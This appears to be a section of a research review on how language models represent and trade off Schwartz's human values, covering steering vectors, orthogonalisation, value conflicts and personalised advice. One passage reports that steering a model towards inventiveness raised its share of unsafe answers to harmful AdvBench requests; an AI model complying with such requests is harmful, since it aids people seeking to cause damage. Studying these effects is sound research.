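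Instruction tuning is another possible cause, since the model was an assistant, but *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found a human-like structure in an assistant too, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the ten values, it extracted one vector from answers to ordinary user questions and another from answers given under an instruction to prioritise the value. It then computed the direction the two vectors share. After centring the ten shared directions, it applied principal component analysis, and two components captured 72.5% of the variation. For ten unrelated directions of equal length, any two components would capture about 22%.

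The positions of the four higher-order values matched the theoretical circle with an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis can rotate and rescale the map to get the best match, and with only four points even a random layout often matches moderately well. The ten values also matched the circle better than random layouts did. The directions in which the two vectors for each value differ did not form a circle, so the circular structure is in what the model's ordinary and instructed answers have in common.

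The most consistent finding across studies of internal directions is that values in the same higher-order group tend to have similar directions. This holds in Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, despite different texts and methods. The order within and between the groups and the degree of opposition are much less certain. For the best vectors of Abootorabi and colleagues, the average cosine was only about 0.4 higher within a family of values than between opposing groups. The difference would be well over 1 on their ideal circle.

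### Asking models to rank statements

A model could represent the circle internally but set its priorities in some other way. Questionnaire answers are one source of evidence. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found that models mostly gave high scores to the values people rank highly and low scores to the rest, though GPT did this much less with a plain prompt. This agreement is evidence about the models' priorities, but not about how they relate values to one another.

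We can learn more about the relations between values from the factors that Ye and colleagues derived from models' answers, although most of the prompts told the model which values to pursue. The risk-taking factor reproduces the axis from openness to conservation, but the social responsibility factor only partly reproduces the axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement. It correlates at 0.65 with benevolence and −0.35 with power, but at zero with achievement, which should also be opposite benevolence.

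In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same Q-sort without assigning them values. In a Q-sort, respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size, so they can't rate everything highly. This one used 140 moral statements, for example that breaking a promise for personal advantage is a serious failure. The nine columns ran from −4 to +4, with room for eight statements in each outermost column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models from four families ranked all 140, and software divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

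To build the human map, Zheng and colleagues grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways. This produced three shared viewpoints, named "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". Each statement's coordinates are its scores in the three viewpoints, so statements with similar scores lie close together. They built each model's map from a principal component analysis of its ten runs.

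The first measure of agreement, Procrustes similarity, is the correlation between the two maps' coordinates after rotating the human map to match the model's as closely as possible. The second is the rank correlation between the two maps' distances for all 9,730 pairs of statements. Both equal 1 for identical maps. The table gives the range for each family across its models and both temperatures.

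| Family | Procrustes similarity | Rank correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.12 to 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Qwen (one of three models) | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Gemini | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.06 |

Agreement is low for every model and lowest for Gemini. The first measure picks the best rotation, so it is above zero even for unrelated maps. By a rough calculation, random positions for 140 statements would score about 0.1, so most of the Gemini results are no better than chance. Among the other models, family is a poor predictor of agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 at temperature zero and its successor V3.1 only 0.14, while GPT-5.2 scored lower than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

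These figures are weak evidence of whether models share the human structure, because the human map shows how 35 people differ from one another, while a model's map shows how its own answers vary when someone repeats the question. That variation may be mostly noise. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time and therefore have no map, though a person who gave the same answer ten times would seem to have clear priorities. At temperature zero, the three models with the highest Procrustes similarity (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) were also the three whose rankings varied most between runs, so the measure may give higher scores to inconsistent models.

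The statements can't test Schwartz's circle either. Forty-two of the 140 are about concern for the welfare of all people, one is about hedonism, and none are about stimulation, humility or control of resources. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task. The lowest column of the "empathic protection" viewpoint includes the statement that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. The instructions called that column "extremely unacceptable", so participants may have been judging the hunger instead of the principle.

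A fairer comparison would either ask each person to sort the statements several times or treat many models as the respondents. It would also need rankings that stay stable when the prompt's wording changes. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings correlated across wordings at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature. These numbers are rough because each wording had only three runs, but they suggest that GPT-5.1, the model closest to the human map, had no stable order of priorities.

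## What steering one value does to the others

Steering a model towards one value often changes its behaviour on other values too. For example, adding a power vector to a negotiation assistant may also make it more ambitious, more cautious or less fair. This cross-value transfer is the main practical reason to care about angles in a value space.

### One unit of power on a circle

Suppose that a model's value directions form a perfect, flat circle. Schwartz's circle has nine wedges, because conformity and tradition share one, so even spacing puts neighbours 40 degrees apart. Each value *j* has a direction $u_j$ of length 1, and we measure how strongly the model expresses the value by projecting its activations onto that direction. Adding the power vector then changes the measurement for value *j* by

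$$\Delta_j = u_j \cdot u_{\text{power}} = \cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two values.

| Value | Angle from power | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | +1.00 |
| Achievement, security | 40° | +0.77 |
| Hedonism, conformity–tradition | 80° | +0.17 |
| Stimulation, benevolence | 120° | −0.50 |
| Self-direction, universalism | 160° | −0.94 |

The nine changes add up to zero. A developer who wanted only a firmer negotiator would also get one that puts much more weight on success and safety, and much less on independence and fairness. In this simple model, steering by two units doubles every change, and steering by minus one unit reverses it.

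### What removing an overlap leaves

Now suppose the developer wants an assistant that is more ambitious but not more domineering. An obvious remedy is to subtract from the achievement vector *a* the part that lies along the power vector *p*:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot p)\,p$$

If power points along (1, 0), achievement is (0.77, 0.64), and the subtraction leaves (0, 0.64). Steering with this vector doesn't change power, but the vector is shorter and no longer points at achievement. It lies 90 degrees from power, and the nearest value is hedonism, at 80 degrees from power. To raise achievement by a full unit, the developer has to stretch the vector to a length of 1.56, which raises hedonism by 1.53 and stimulation by 1.35, both more than achievement.

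Hedonism is the sum of 0.17 units of power and 0.98 units of the new achievement direction, so subtracting both leaves nothing. The same happens to the other seven values, because a flat circle has only two orthogonal directions.

The order of removal matters because the first value keeps its whole vector, but the geometry gives no reason to prefer either order. Subtracting power from achievement leaves an achievement vector that resembles hedonism. If the developer subtracts achievement from power instead, achievement stays unchanged and the new power vector is close to security, 10 degrees away.

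Symmetric orthogonalisation avoids this choice by turning both vectors away from each other until they form a right angle. Here, each turns by 25 degrees and keeps a cosine of 0.91 with the original. But the values are still measured along the original directions, and the new achievement vector is 65 degrees from the original power direction, so steering with it still raises power by 0.42. With subtraction, steering with the unchanged power vector still raises achievement by 0.77.

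To adjust achievement and power separately, the developer needs one vector at right angles to the direction that measures power and another at right angles to the direction that measures achievement. On the flat circle, these two vectors are 140 degrees apart (cosine −0.77), so even in this simplest case, steering vectors orthogonal to each other would not give separate control.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so value vectors need not lie in one plane. If half of each vector's squared length lies in the plane of the circle and the other half in a direction unique to that value, removing everything one vector shares with the other eight leaves 78% of its length. Making a vector orthogonal to the others removes less of it when more of its direction is distinct.

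### Transfer among twenty values

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering has the effects that the circle predicts. After measuring the angles between their 20 value vectors, they steered models towards each value in turn. For each of the other 19 values, they gave the models questions with a choice between an answer that expresses that value and a neutral one. Transfer is the change in how often the model picks the value-expressing answer. The results form a 20-by-20 table, with 380 entries for pairs of different values.

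Some steering vectors raise almost every value, and some values rise with every vector. Ong and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. Abootorabi and colleagues centred the table by subtracting its row and column averages to isolate the effect specific to each pair of vector and value.

Subtracting each row's average makes the table easier to compare with a circle, but it hides whether a value fell. Suppose that steering towards power raises achievement by 12 percentage points, hedonism by 8 and benevolence by 4. After subtracting the average of 8, the scores are +4, 0 and −4, so benevolence seems to have fallen although it rose. Something like this may well happen in the experiment, because every contrast-based vector points from neutral answers towards answers that express some value. The centred scores therefore show that compatible values gain more than opposing ones,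 but they don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that steering suppresses opposing values.

Abootorabi and colleagues calculated a transfer score by multiplying each pair's centred score by the cosine that the circle predicts for that pair, then averaging over all 380 pairs. They did this for seven steering methods on two models, giving 14 results. The transfer score correlated at 0.84 with how well a method's angles fit the circle, and at 0.78 with how much the method improved accuracy on the target value. With 14 results, a gap of 0.06 is no evidence that geometry is the better predictor. The gap is 0.18 for a second score, which uses only the ranking of pairs by family and higher-order group, but this is uncertain too. The results also fall into two clusters, methods based on contrasts and methods optimised on behaviour, so anything else that distinguishes the clusters would predict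 transfer too.

Comparing methods that steer about equally well is more convincing. In Qwen3.5-9B, the four contrast-based methods improved accuracy on the target by 9.4 to 11.7 points, and one of the optimised methods improved it by 9.6. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the transfer at each of the ten possible distances around the circle and checked whether it fell as the distance grew. On a scale where 1 means a steady fall, the contrast-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and that optimised method scored 0.08. In Llama 3.1, the contrast-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the optimised ones scored below zero. Ten averages in random order would reach 0.33 about one time in six, so chance could produce the lowest of the contrast-based scores but would rarely produce the highest.

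Two features of the experiment limit what a developer can learn from it about a particular pair of values. Each value had 200 items, of which 20 were held out for testing, so one question changes an accuracy score by 5 percentage points. The overlapping value labels that may have inflated the fit of the angles could also have inflated the transfer between neighbouring values, and Abootorabi and colleagues didn't check for this.

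### Making personality vectors orthogonal

Most tests of orthogonal steering vectors use the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) rather than values. A trait describes how someone tends to behave, while a value describes what they consider important, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that the trait directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct overlap considerably, with a cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness. This makes the order in which overlap is removed important. Based on the paper's cosines, openness would keep its full length if it were processed first, but only 65% if it were processed last. Making the directions strictly orthogonal weakened the steering effect, though the paper doesn't report by how much, so it removes overlap only between pairs with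 a cosine above 0.5.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides the missing numbers. It compares the original vectors with five versions that remove some or all of the overlap. The researchers steered each model up and down on a trait, asked it questions from a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and down in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for the original vectors and the symmetrically orthogonalised ones.

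| Steered trait | Original: effect on the trait | Original: largest side effect | Orthogonal: effect on the trait | Orthogonal: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
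| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors orthogonal didn't weaken steering here. The average effect on the steered trait went from 3.08 to 3.14. But it hardly reduced the side effects, whose average size fell only from 3.08 to 2.86. In Ministral-8B-Instruct, the orthogonal neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.1 and lowered extraversion by 1.1.

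The persistent side effects are partly to be expected from the circle example. Symmetric orthogonalisation turned the vectors only moderately, and they kept 83% to 94% of their original signal, so they can still overlap with the directions the model uses for the other traits.

The measurements may also exaggerate the side effects. The decimals in the results fit averages over the 8 to 10 questions about the steered trait, which suggests that the judge rated the same few answers on all five traits. One answer can easily display several traits. In an example from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, a model steered towards low conscientiousness answers a question about an essay by saying it hates essays, will probably fail and wants to play video games. A judge could reasonably call this careless, anxious and disagreeable. The steering was also very strong, with effects of about 3 on a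 scale where the largest possible difference is 4, which left little room for the target trait to change more than the others.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that making the steering directions orthogonal makes the text less fluent, but something else that differed from their earlier work may be responsible. When they steered the model towards high openness, fluency fell from 5.0 in the earlier work to about 4.4, and towards low openness it fell from 3.8 to 2.8. Fluency fell about as much with a milder method, which left cosines of up to 0.53 between directions, as it did with full orthogonality.

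Bhandari and colleagues also report that subtracting overlaps one trait at a time destroyed the meaning of some vectors, and they attribute this to the order of removal. Steering up on conscientiousness with these vectors lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering up on extraversion lowered it by 3.1. These effects are as strong as the original ones but reversed. Subtraction always leaves the first vector unchanged, so it can't produce the signal retention of −1.00 that they list for this method. The more likely cause is that the software flipped the signs of some vectors, which standard routines for this calculation can do. The order of removal matters, but this experiment is poor evidence of how much.

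### Training each vector to ignore the others

A developer can also use training to separate the vectors. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* trains a classifier to distinguish high from low levels of one trait and uses its weights as the steering vector. It trains the next classifier on a mix of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts along the first vector. Because those shifts carry no information about the second trait, the classifier learns to ignore them, and its vector ends up nearly at right angles to the first.

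The goal of the main test is to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted and neurotic but less agreeable. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so a large increase suggests the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion (raise) | Neuroticism (raise) | Agreeableness (lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
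| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

This combination is hard to reach because, according to the cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, both of the other changes pull extraversion down. Extraversion did move least with the separately trained vectors, and training in sequence overcame much of this interference. However, the vectors had almost no effect at randomly chosen layers, so small cosines weren't enough without a good choice of layer. Because the test moves three traits at once, it shows that the method can reach an unusual combination, but not how much each vector changes the other traits by itself.

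This method also depends on order, because each classifier learns to ignore shifts only from earlier vectors.

### Overlapping vectors with small side effects

*PERSONA* left its vectors for nervousness and carelessness overlapping, with a cosine of 0.60. Increasing the strength of the nervousness vector from 0 to 2 raised the model's nervousness score by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale and its carelessness score by 15.4. The increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness, whereas the simple projection rule would have predicted 60%.

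For comparison, the researchers tested compassion and outgoingness, a pair they regarded as independent. With outgoingness held at a fixed strength, each additional unit of compassion raised agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, a side effect of 11%. That isn't far below the 18% for the pair that was supposed to overlap more. But agreeableness was already at about 90 before they added any compassion, so it had little room to rise, which makes the side effect look proportionally larger.

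The side effects were also additive. The inventiveness vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervousness vector alone raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4. If this holds for other pairs and strengths, a developer could measure each vector's side effects once, then predict and correct for those of any combination. Overlapping vectors with predictable side effects may do less harm than orthogonal vectors with unpredictable ones.

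Side effects of 18% are hard to reconcile with those of Bhandari and colleagues, which were nearly as large as the main effects. The studies used different models, questions and ways of extracting vectors. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports strong overlaps between trait directions, while *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports several that are nearly orthogonal. The latter also found that an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. Side effects measured under neutral prompts may therefore differ from those in a product whose prompt already describes a character.

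### The scale of a side effect

A side effect of 18% is meaningful only if the two scores are comparable and reliable. *PERSONA* checked its ratings on 200 answers, and those from GPT-4.1-mini had an average correlation of 0.91 with the mean rating of three human experts. Ratings of values may be less dependable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts support or oppose Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10. The sign-flip rate between models was 48%, so one model often rated a text as supporting a value when another rated it as opposing that value. A study that relies on a single model's ratings could easily get the direction of a small side effect wrong.

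Kim and colleagues got steadier results by asking which of two texts expresses a value more strongly. They then gave each text a score θ such that the probability of text *i* winning against text *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

This method reduced the sign-flip rate to 29% and agreed better with human labels. But its scores are fit separately for each value, so a two-point change in power isn't necessarily as large as a two-point change in benevolence. The method is better at showing whether a side effect exists than at comparing its size with the main effect.

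*VALUEFLOW* also tests steering on ten models and four theories of values, duties and rights. Each request specifies one or more values and how strongly the answer should express them. The models responded asymmetrically to changes in the requested strength, unlike in the circle example, where equal steps up and down have equal and opposite effects. Kim and colleagues also report "strong-anchor dominance" among their main findings. The name suggests that a strong target can override weaker ones. If so, the effects of combined targets wouldn't simply add up as they did in *PERSONA*.

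Steering a value up and down can have unequal effects when its score is already near the ceiling. In *PERSONA*, the model scored 93.5 for dependability without steering. Adding one unit of the dependability vector raised the score to 93.7, while subtracting one unit lowered it to 68.9. The ceiling can also hide side effects. If another vector also pushed towards dependability, the score would barely rise, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the two vectors were independent.

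### When is spillover an error?

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for steering one value to change others. Bhandari and colleagues treat an effect on another trait as interference. Abootorabi and colleagues score a method higher if steering towards one value helps neighbouring values more than opposing ones. The same behaviour could therefore cause a vector to fail the first evaluation and score well on the second.

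Prioritising a value means favouring it over others when they conflict, so some spillover is expected. Suppose a user has one free day and asks an assistant whether to attend a family ceremony or go skydiving. If steering towards tradition makes the assistant recommend the ceremony more often, it must recommend skydiving less often. If the assistant spoke warmly about customs but recommended skydiving just as often, steering would have changed its language but not its priorities. No steering vector can remove this effect, because the user has time for only one of the two activities.

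Spillover also occurs when a question doesn't force a choice between values. Suppose a user with no other plans for the evening asks whether to try a new restaurant. If the assistant steered towards tradition now advises against it, the vector has also added a dislike of novelty. This may be true of traditional people on average, but not of every user. The questions in Abootorabi and colleagues' test are of this kind, since the alternative is always a neutral answer. A fall in an opposing value there would reflect an association the model has learned rather than a trade-off required by the question.

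Learned associations can also be stereotypes. *PERSONA* reports cosines of 0.75 between calmness and dependability and 0.64 between outgoingness and carelessness, and attributes them to cultural stereotypes in the training text. Being outgoing doesn't require carelessness, so a company that steers a sales assistant to be more outgoing and finds it getting order details wrong has good reason to remove the overlap, even if the model has accurately learned how people write about outgoing characters.

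A side effect can also match human psychology and still be unacceptable. *PERSONA* also tested steered models on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Without steering, 25.3% of the answers were unsafe. Steering towards inventiveness, which includes a taste for novelty and the unconventional, raised this to 29.8%. Steering towards consistency, which includes a preference for routine and tradition, lowered it to 20.5%. The pattern fits the opposition between openness and conformity, since refusing a harmful request means following a rule. But a developer who wants livelier fiction would count the extra unsafe answers as an error.

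Spillover is often useful for predicting what people think. Kim and colleagues steered models with whole profiles of values to predict survey answers. For one model, Phi-4, this raised accuracy on religion, one of the attributes they tested, from 44.5% to 57.4%. Changing one value and leaving the rest at their defaults would miss much of what distinguishes a devout person from a secular one.

A developer can distinguish these cases by testing each vector on two sets of questions, one in which the steered value competes with another and one in which only the other value is at stake. If answers change only in the first set, that suggests the model is trading one value for the other. If they change in both, that suggests the vector also links the two values, and the developer has to decide whether the product should have that link.

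## Does an independent representation remove value tradeoffs?

Even if a developer could adjust every value in a model separately, values would still conflict in some requests. Conflicts between values have two sources, interference and scarcity. Interference occurs when training or steering a model towards one value damages another, although the model could have served both better. Scarcity occurs when no available action fully serves both values. Independent representations may reduce interference, but they can't remove scarcity, because it depends on which actions are available, not on how the model represents values.

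### Four letters about unpaid rent

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write to a tenant who is two months behind on the rent. The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for four possible letters.

| Letter | Protects the landlord's income | Kind to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens eviction | 9 | 1 |
| Offers a payment plan | 6 | 6 |
| Forgives the debt | 1 | 9 |
| Gives a vague reminder | 4 | 4 |

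The vague reminder is worse than the payment plan on both values. If the model writes it because training for kindness has weakened its ability to be firm, that is interference, and fixing it gains two points on each value. The other three letters form the Pareto frontier. Making the model's directions for the two values orthogonal may help it find the payment plan, but it doesn't change the scores, and still no letter scores 9 on both.

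Someone also still has to choose among the three letters. If a letter's worth is a weighted sum of its scores, the payment plan is best when the landlord's income has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. Above that range the threat is best, and below it forgiving the debt is best.

The income and kindness scores correlate at −0.88 across the four letters. A developer might try to remove this conflict by replacing the kindness score with the part of it that income doesn't predict. On this new axis, the payment plan scores 1.9, forgiving the debt 0.5, the threat −0.5 and the reminder −1.9. The new axis is uncorrelated with income, and the payment plan beats forgiveness on both, so forgiveness is no longer on the frontier. But forgiveness is still the kindest letter. The conflict looks smaller only because the new axis measures how much kinder a letter is than income predicts, rather than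 how kind it is.

The improved frontiers in Multi-Value Alignment and OrthAlign are good evidence that earlier training methods caused some of the conflict between values. They don't show how much conflict is unavoidable, because the frontier that Xu and colleagues report consists of the best models they built, and a better method could push it further out.

Their scores are also averages over many prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness compete when someone asks how to get into a locked house, but hardly at all when someone asks for a soup recipe. Suppose 90% of the test prompts are like the recipe, and a new method raises both scores by one point on those prompts only. Both averages rise by 0.9 points, even though the scores haven't changed on the prompts where the two values compete. Reporting scores separately for the two kinds of prompt would show where the improvement came from.

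Tensions between values are common in some uses of chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found such tensions in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### When worth adds up value by value

The weighted sum for the letters assumes that a point of kindness is worth the same however well the letter protects the landlord's income. Economists have worked out when such sums are justified. A group of values is preferentially independent if a person ranks its possible levels in the same order wherever the remaining values are fixed. The classic result comes from Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*. Suppose someone can rank all the options consistently, small changes never cause sudden jumps in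 the ranking, and at least three values matter. If every group of values is preferentially independent, then some sum

$$U = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

ranks the options exactly as the person does.

The case of only two values needs an extra condition. The pair (a, q) stands for an option with level a of one value and level q of the other. If (a, q) is as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is as good as (c, q), then (a, r) must be as good as (c, p). Any ranking by a sum has this property, because adding the two equalities cancels the terms for b and q.

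The sum may appear only after rescaling. If worth is the product of two positive quantities, taking logarithms turns it into a sum without changing the order of the options. No rescaling can produce a sum when the order itself reverses, as in this example about a town's officials.

| | Officials follow the rules | Officials ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fair rules | 10 | 4 |
| Unfair rules | 0 | 3 |

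Following the rules is better in the top row and worse in the bottom row. If the contributions of conformity and fairness were simply added together, following the rules would have to be better in both rows or worse in both. The worth of conformity here depends on fairness, so the two values aren't preferentially independent.

Like courage and benevolence, they can still be uncorrelated, for example if all four kinds of town are equally common. The letters are the opposite case, because their scores correlate strongly but a landlord can still rank them by adding the scores. So we can't tell from survey correlations or the angle between two vectors whether overall worth is a sum of separate scores. If a developer gives a model a fixed push towards conformity, the model becomes more obedient under both kinds of rules. That helps in one row and does harm in the other, even if the push doesn't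 change the model's concern for fairness at all.

Adding up the separate worth of each value is harder to justify when outcomes are uncertain. For choices between gambles, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a stricter condition, that preferences depend only on the probabilities for each value taken separately. Suppose one coin toss leads to either full honesty and full kindness or neither, and a second leads to either full honesty alone or full kindness alone. Each value has a 50% chance in both gambles, so a sum rates them equally. Someone who wants to avoid an answer that is both dishonest and cruel will prefer the second gamble, and no sum of separate worths can represent that preference.

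### How models act when values collide

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in situations where two values compete. It used 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's circle, with a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each pair. In a conflict between power and universalism, for example, a country wants to build a water project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. Variations on these scenarios gave 1,440 questions, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed a value.

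The models' priorities in these conflicts differed from those they reported on Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. After centring, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Self-direction rose by 0.65, while conformity fell by 0.99 and universalism by 0.53. Averaged across the values, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at random.

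These changes don't follow the circle. Tradition and conformity share a wedge, but tradition rose and conformity fell. Tradition also rose together with self-direction, its opposite on the circle. When the choice had to be immediate and binding, with high stakes, tradition fell by 0.54 and conformity rose by 0.33, so the two again moved in opposite directions. Security rose by 0.58 and hedonism fell by 0.47, and both changes appeared in every model. The particular scenarios may explain some of this, since each value appeared in only a few kinds of conflict. The study also can't show that opposite values conflict more than neighbouring ones, because it didn't pair neighbours such as achievement and power.

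Zhang and colleagues could easily change which side a model took. They asked it to argue for one value, to argue for the other, or simply to decide. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the target value was strongest when the model argued for it and weakest when it argued against it. The average difference was 2.46 points. Telling GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as supreme put that value first in all 20 tests, even for power and hedonism, which had ranked ninth or tenth. This control is useful, but it settles a conflict by choosing one value over the other, so the country in the scenario still can't have both its dam and an undamaged river.

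The models were less flexible about which values they endorsed. When asked to criticise a value, all ten models still described universalism and self-direction in neutral or favourable terms, and half did so for security and benevolence. All ten criticised the other six values. Power and conformity received slightly negative ratings even when the researchers asked the models to praise them. A model can therefore argue for power on request while showing little sign of approving of it.

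A model's own preference may also limit how far it follows someone else's. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CLASH* with 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, in areas such as medicine and business. They asked a model whether an action was acceptable, then asked again from the viewpoint of a character who prioritised one of the competing values. Suppose 0 means the model always sides with safety and 1 means it always sides with self-esteem. If it starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.1 for a character who prioritises safety, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.3, or 67%. If it moves from 0.3 to 0.8 for a character who prioritises self-esteem, it has moved 0.5 out of a possible 0.7, or 71%.

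Across models and pairs of values, the more a model initially preferred one value, the less steering tended to move it towards the other. The correlation was weak overall (−0.243, which accounts for about 6% of the variation), but much stronger for Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547). It was not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. The effect probably doesn't come from how steering was measured. If steering always left a model's preference at 0.05 or 0.95, a model that initially preferred safety to self-esteem would seem harder to steer towards safety, not towards self-esteem.

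In *CLASH*, Lee and colleagues cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that many values are incompatible in particular situations, so people have to prioritise one. Some of the paper's characters endorse both values equally, so the right answer is that the decision is ambiguous. GPT-5 recognised the ambiguity in only 24% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 51%, though both were right about 95% of the time when a character acknowledged both values but leaned towards one. Newer models may do better. The failure matters because users of a model that always favours one value won't see that they have a choice to make.

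### People who don't fit the circle

A perfect circle also limits which people a system can describe. If someone's centred priorities lie exactly on it, two numbers, *x* and *y*, determine all of them:

$$s_j = x\cos\theta_j + y\sin\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle of value *j*. With ten evenly spaced values, power and universalism are exactly opposite, so a person's score on one is always the negative of their score on the other, and nobody can be high on both. With nine wedges, the two are 160 degrees apart, and scoring high on both is mathematically possible. But someone one point above their own average on both would have to be 5.8 points above it on conformity and tradition and 5.4 points below it on hedonism, which is impossible on a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 6.

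Some people can be above average on both self-transcendence and self-enhancement if the two are less negatively correlated than the circle requires. In the data from 104 countries, they correlated at −0.56 on average. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, about 15% of people are above the population average on both. A health minister who seeks office to protect strangers could easily be one of them.

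The five groups of people in *Do LLMs Have Values?* seem to be direct evidence of unusual profiles. The groups come from about 95,000 respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey.

| Share of respondents | Description in the text | Top three values in the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | Power, universalism, conformity |
| 24.4% | Low on all ten values | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism |
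| 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | Power, self-direction, universalism |
| 13.7% | High power and self-direction | Universalism, tradition, conformity |
| 10.5% | High stimulation, power and self-direction | Stimulation, power, self-direction |

The 10.5% group is interesting because power is far from both stimulation and self-direction on the circle. Most of the well-known commercial models resembled this group. But the descriptions of two other groups, which together contain about half of the respondents, contradict the table.

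The scoring is a bigger problem. The survey didn't ask Schwartz's questions, so five language models voted on which values each of 242 items expresses. All five assigned the question "how important are friends in your life" to both stimulation and conformity, although friendship seems closer to benevolence. Stimulation and conformity are on opposite sides of the circle, so anyone who cares about friends scores higher on two opposing values. The assignment itself can therefore produce profiles that don't fit the circle.

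The scores are also plain averages from 0 to 1, and the paper doesn't describe centring them. This is why a quarter of the respondents can score low on every value, and some of those who score high on several may simply give high ratings. The power score probably depends on very few questions, since the changes in power in the paper's steering tests are nearly all multiples of about 0.165, as they would be if the score averaged two four-point questions. The 10.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people combine these values.

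Poole and Jahanbakhsh started from better measurements. They gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to 959 Americans and centred the answers, which gave each person a separate score for each of 19 values. They chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each top-ranked value, and tested how well a model's advice in situations of conflict matched each profile. For every question, a classifier rated the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplied each rating by the person's score for that value and targeted the two values with the highest products.

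The table shows the main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The match is the rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values expressed in the advice, calculated using only the values relevant to the question.

| What the model received | Match with the profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 priorities | 0.292 |
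| The most relevant priorities | 0.372 |
| The same, plus training on the two target values | 0.522 |

Demographic information was almost useless, which counts against inferring people's values from their group. Personalisation also helped some people more than others, and those whose top value belonged to self-enhancement were the hardest to serve. In the two worst-matched groups, the correlation between the model's advice and the person's priorities was −0.04 without personalisation and rose to 0.41 and 0.48 with the best method. In the best-matched group, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the model's cautious, prosocial defaults are responsible. This fits the tendency not to endorse power that Zhang and colleagues found, and the link between preference and steering in *CLASH*.

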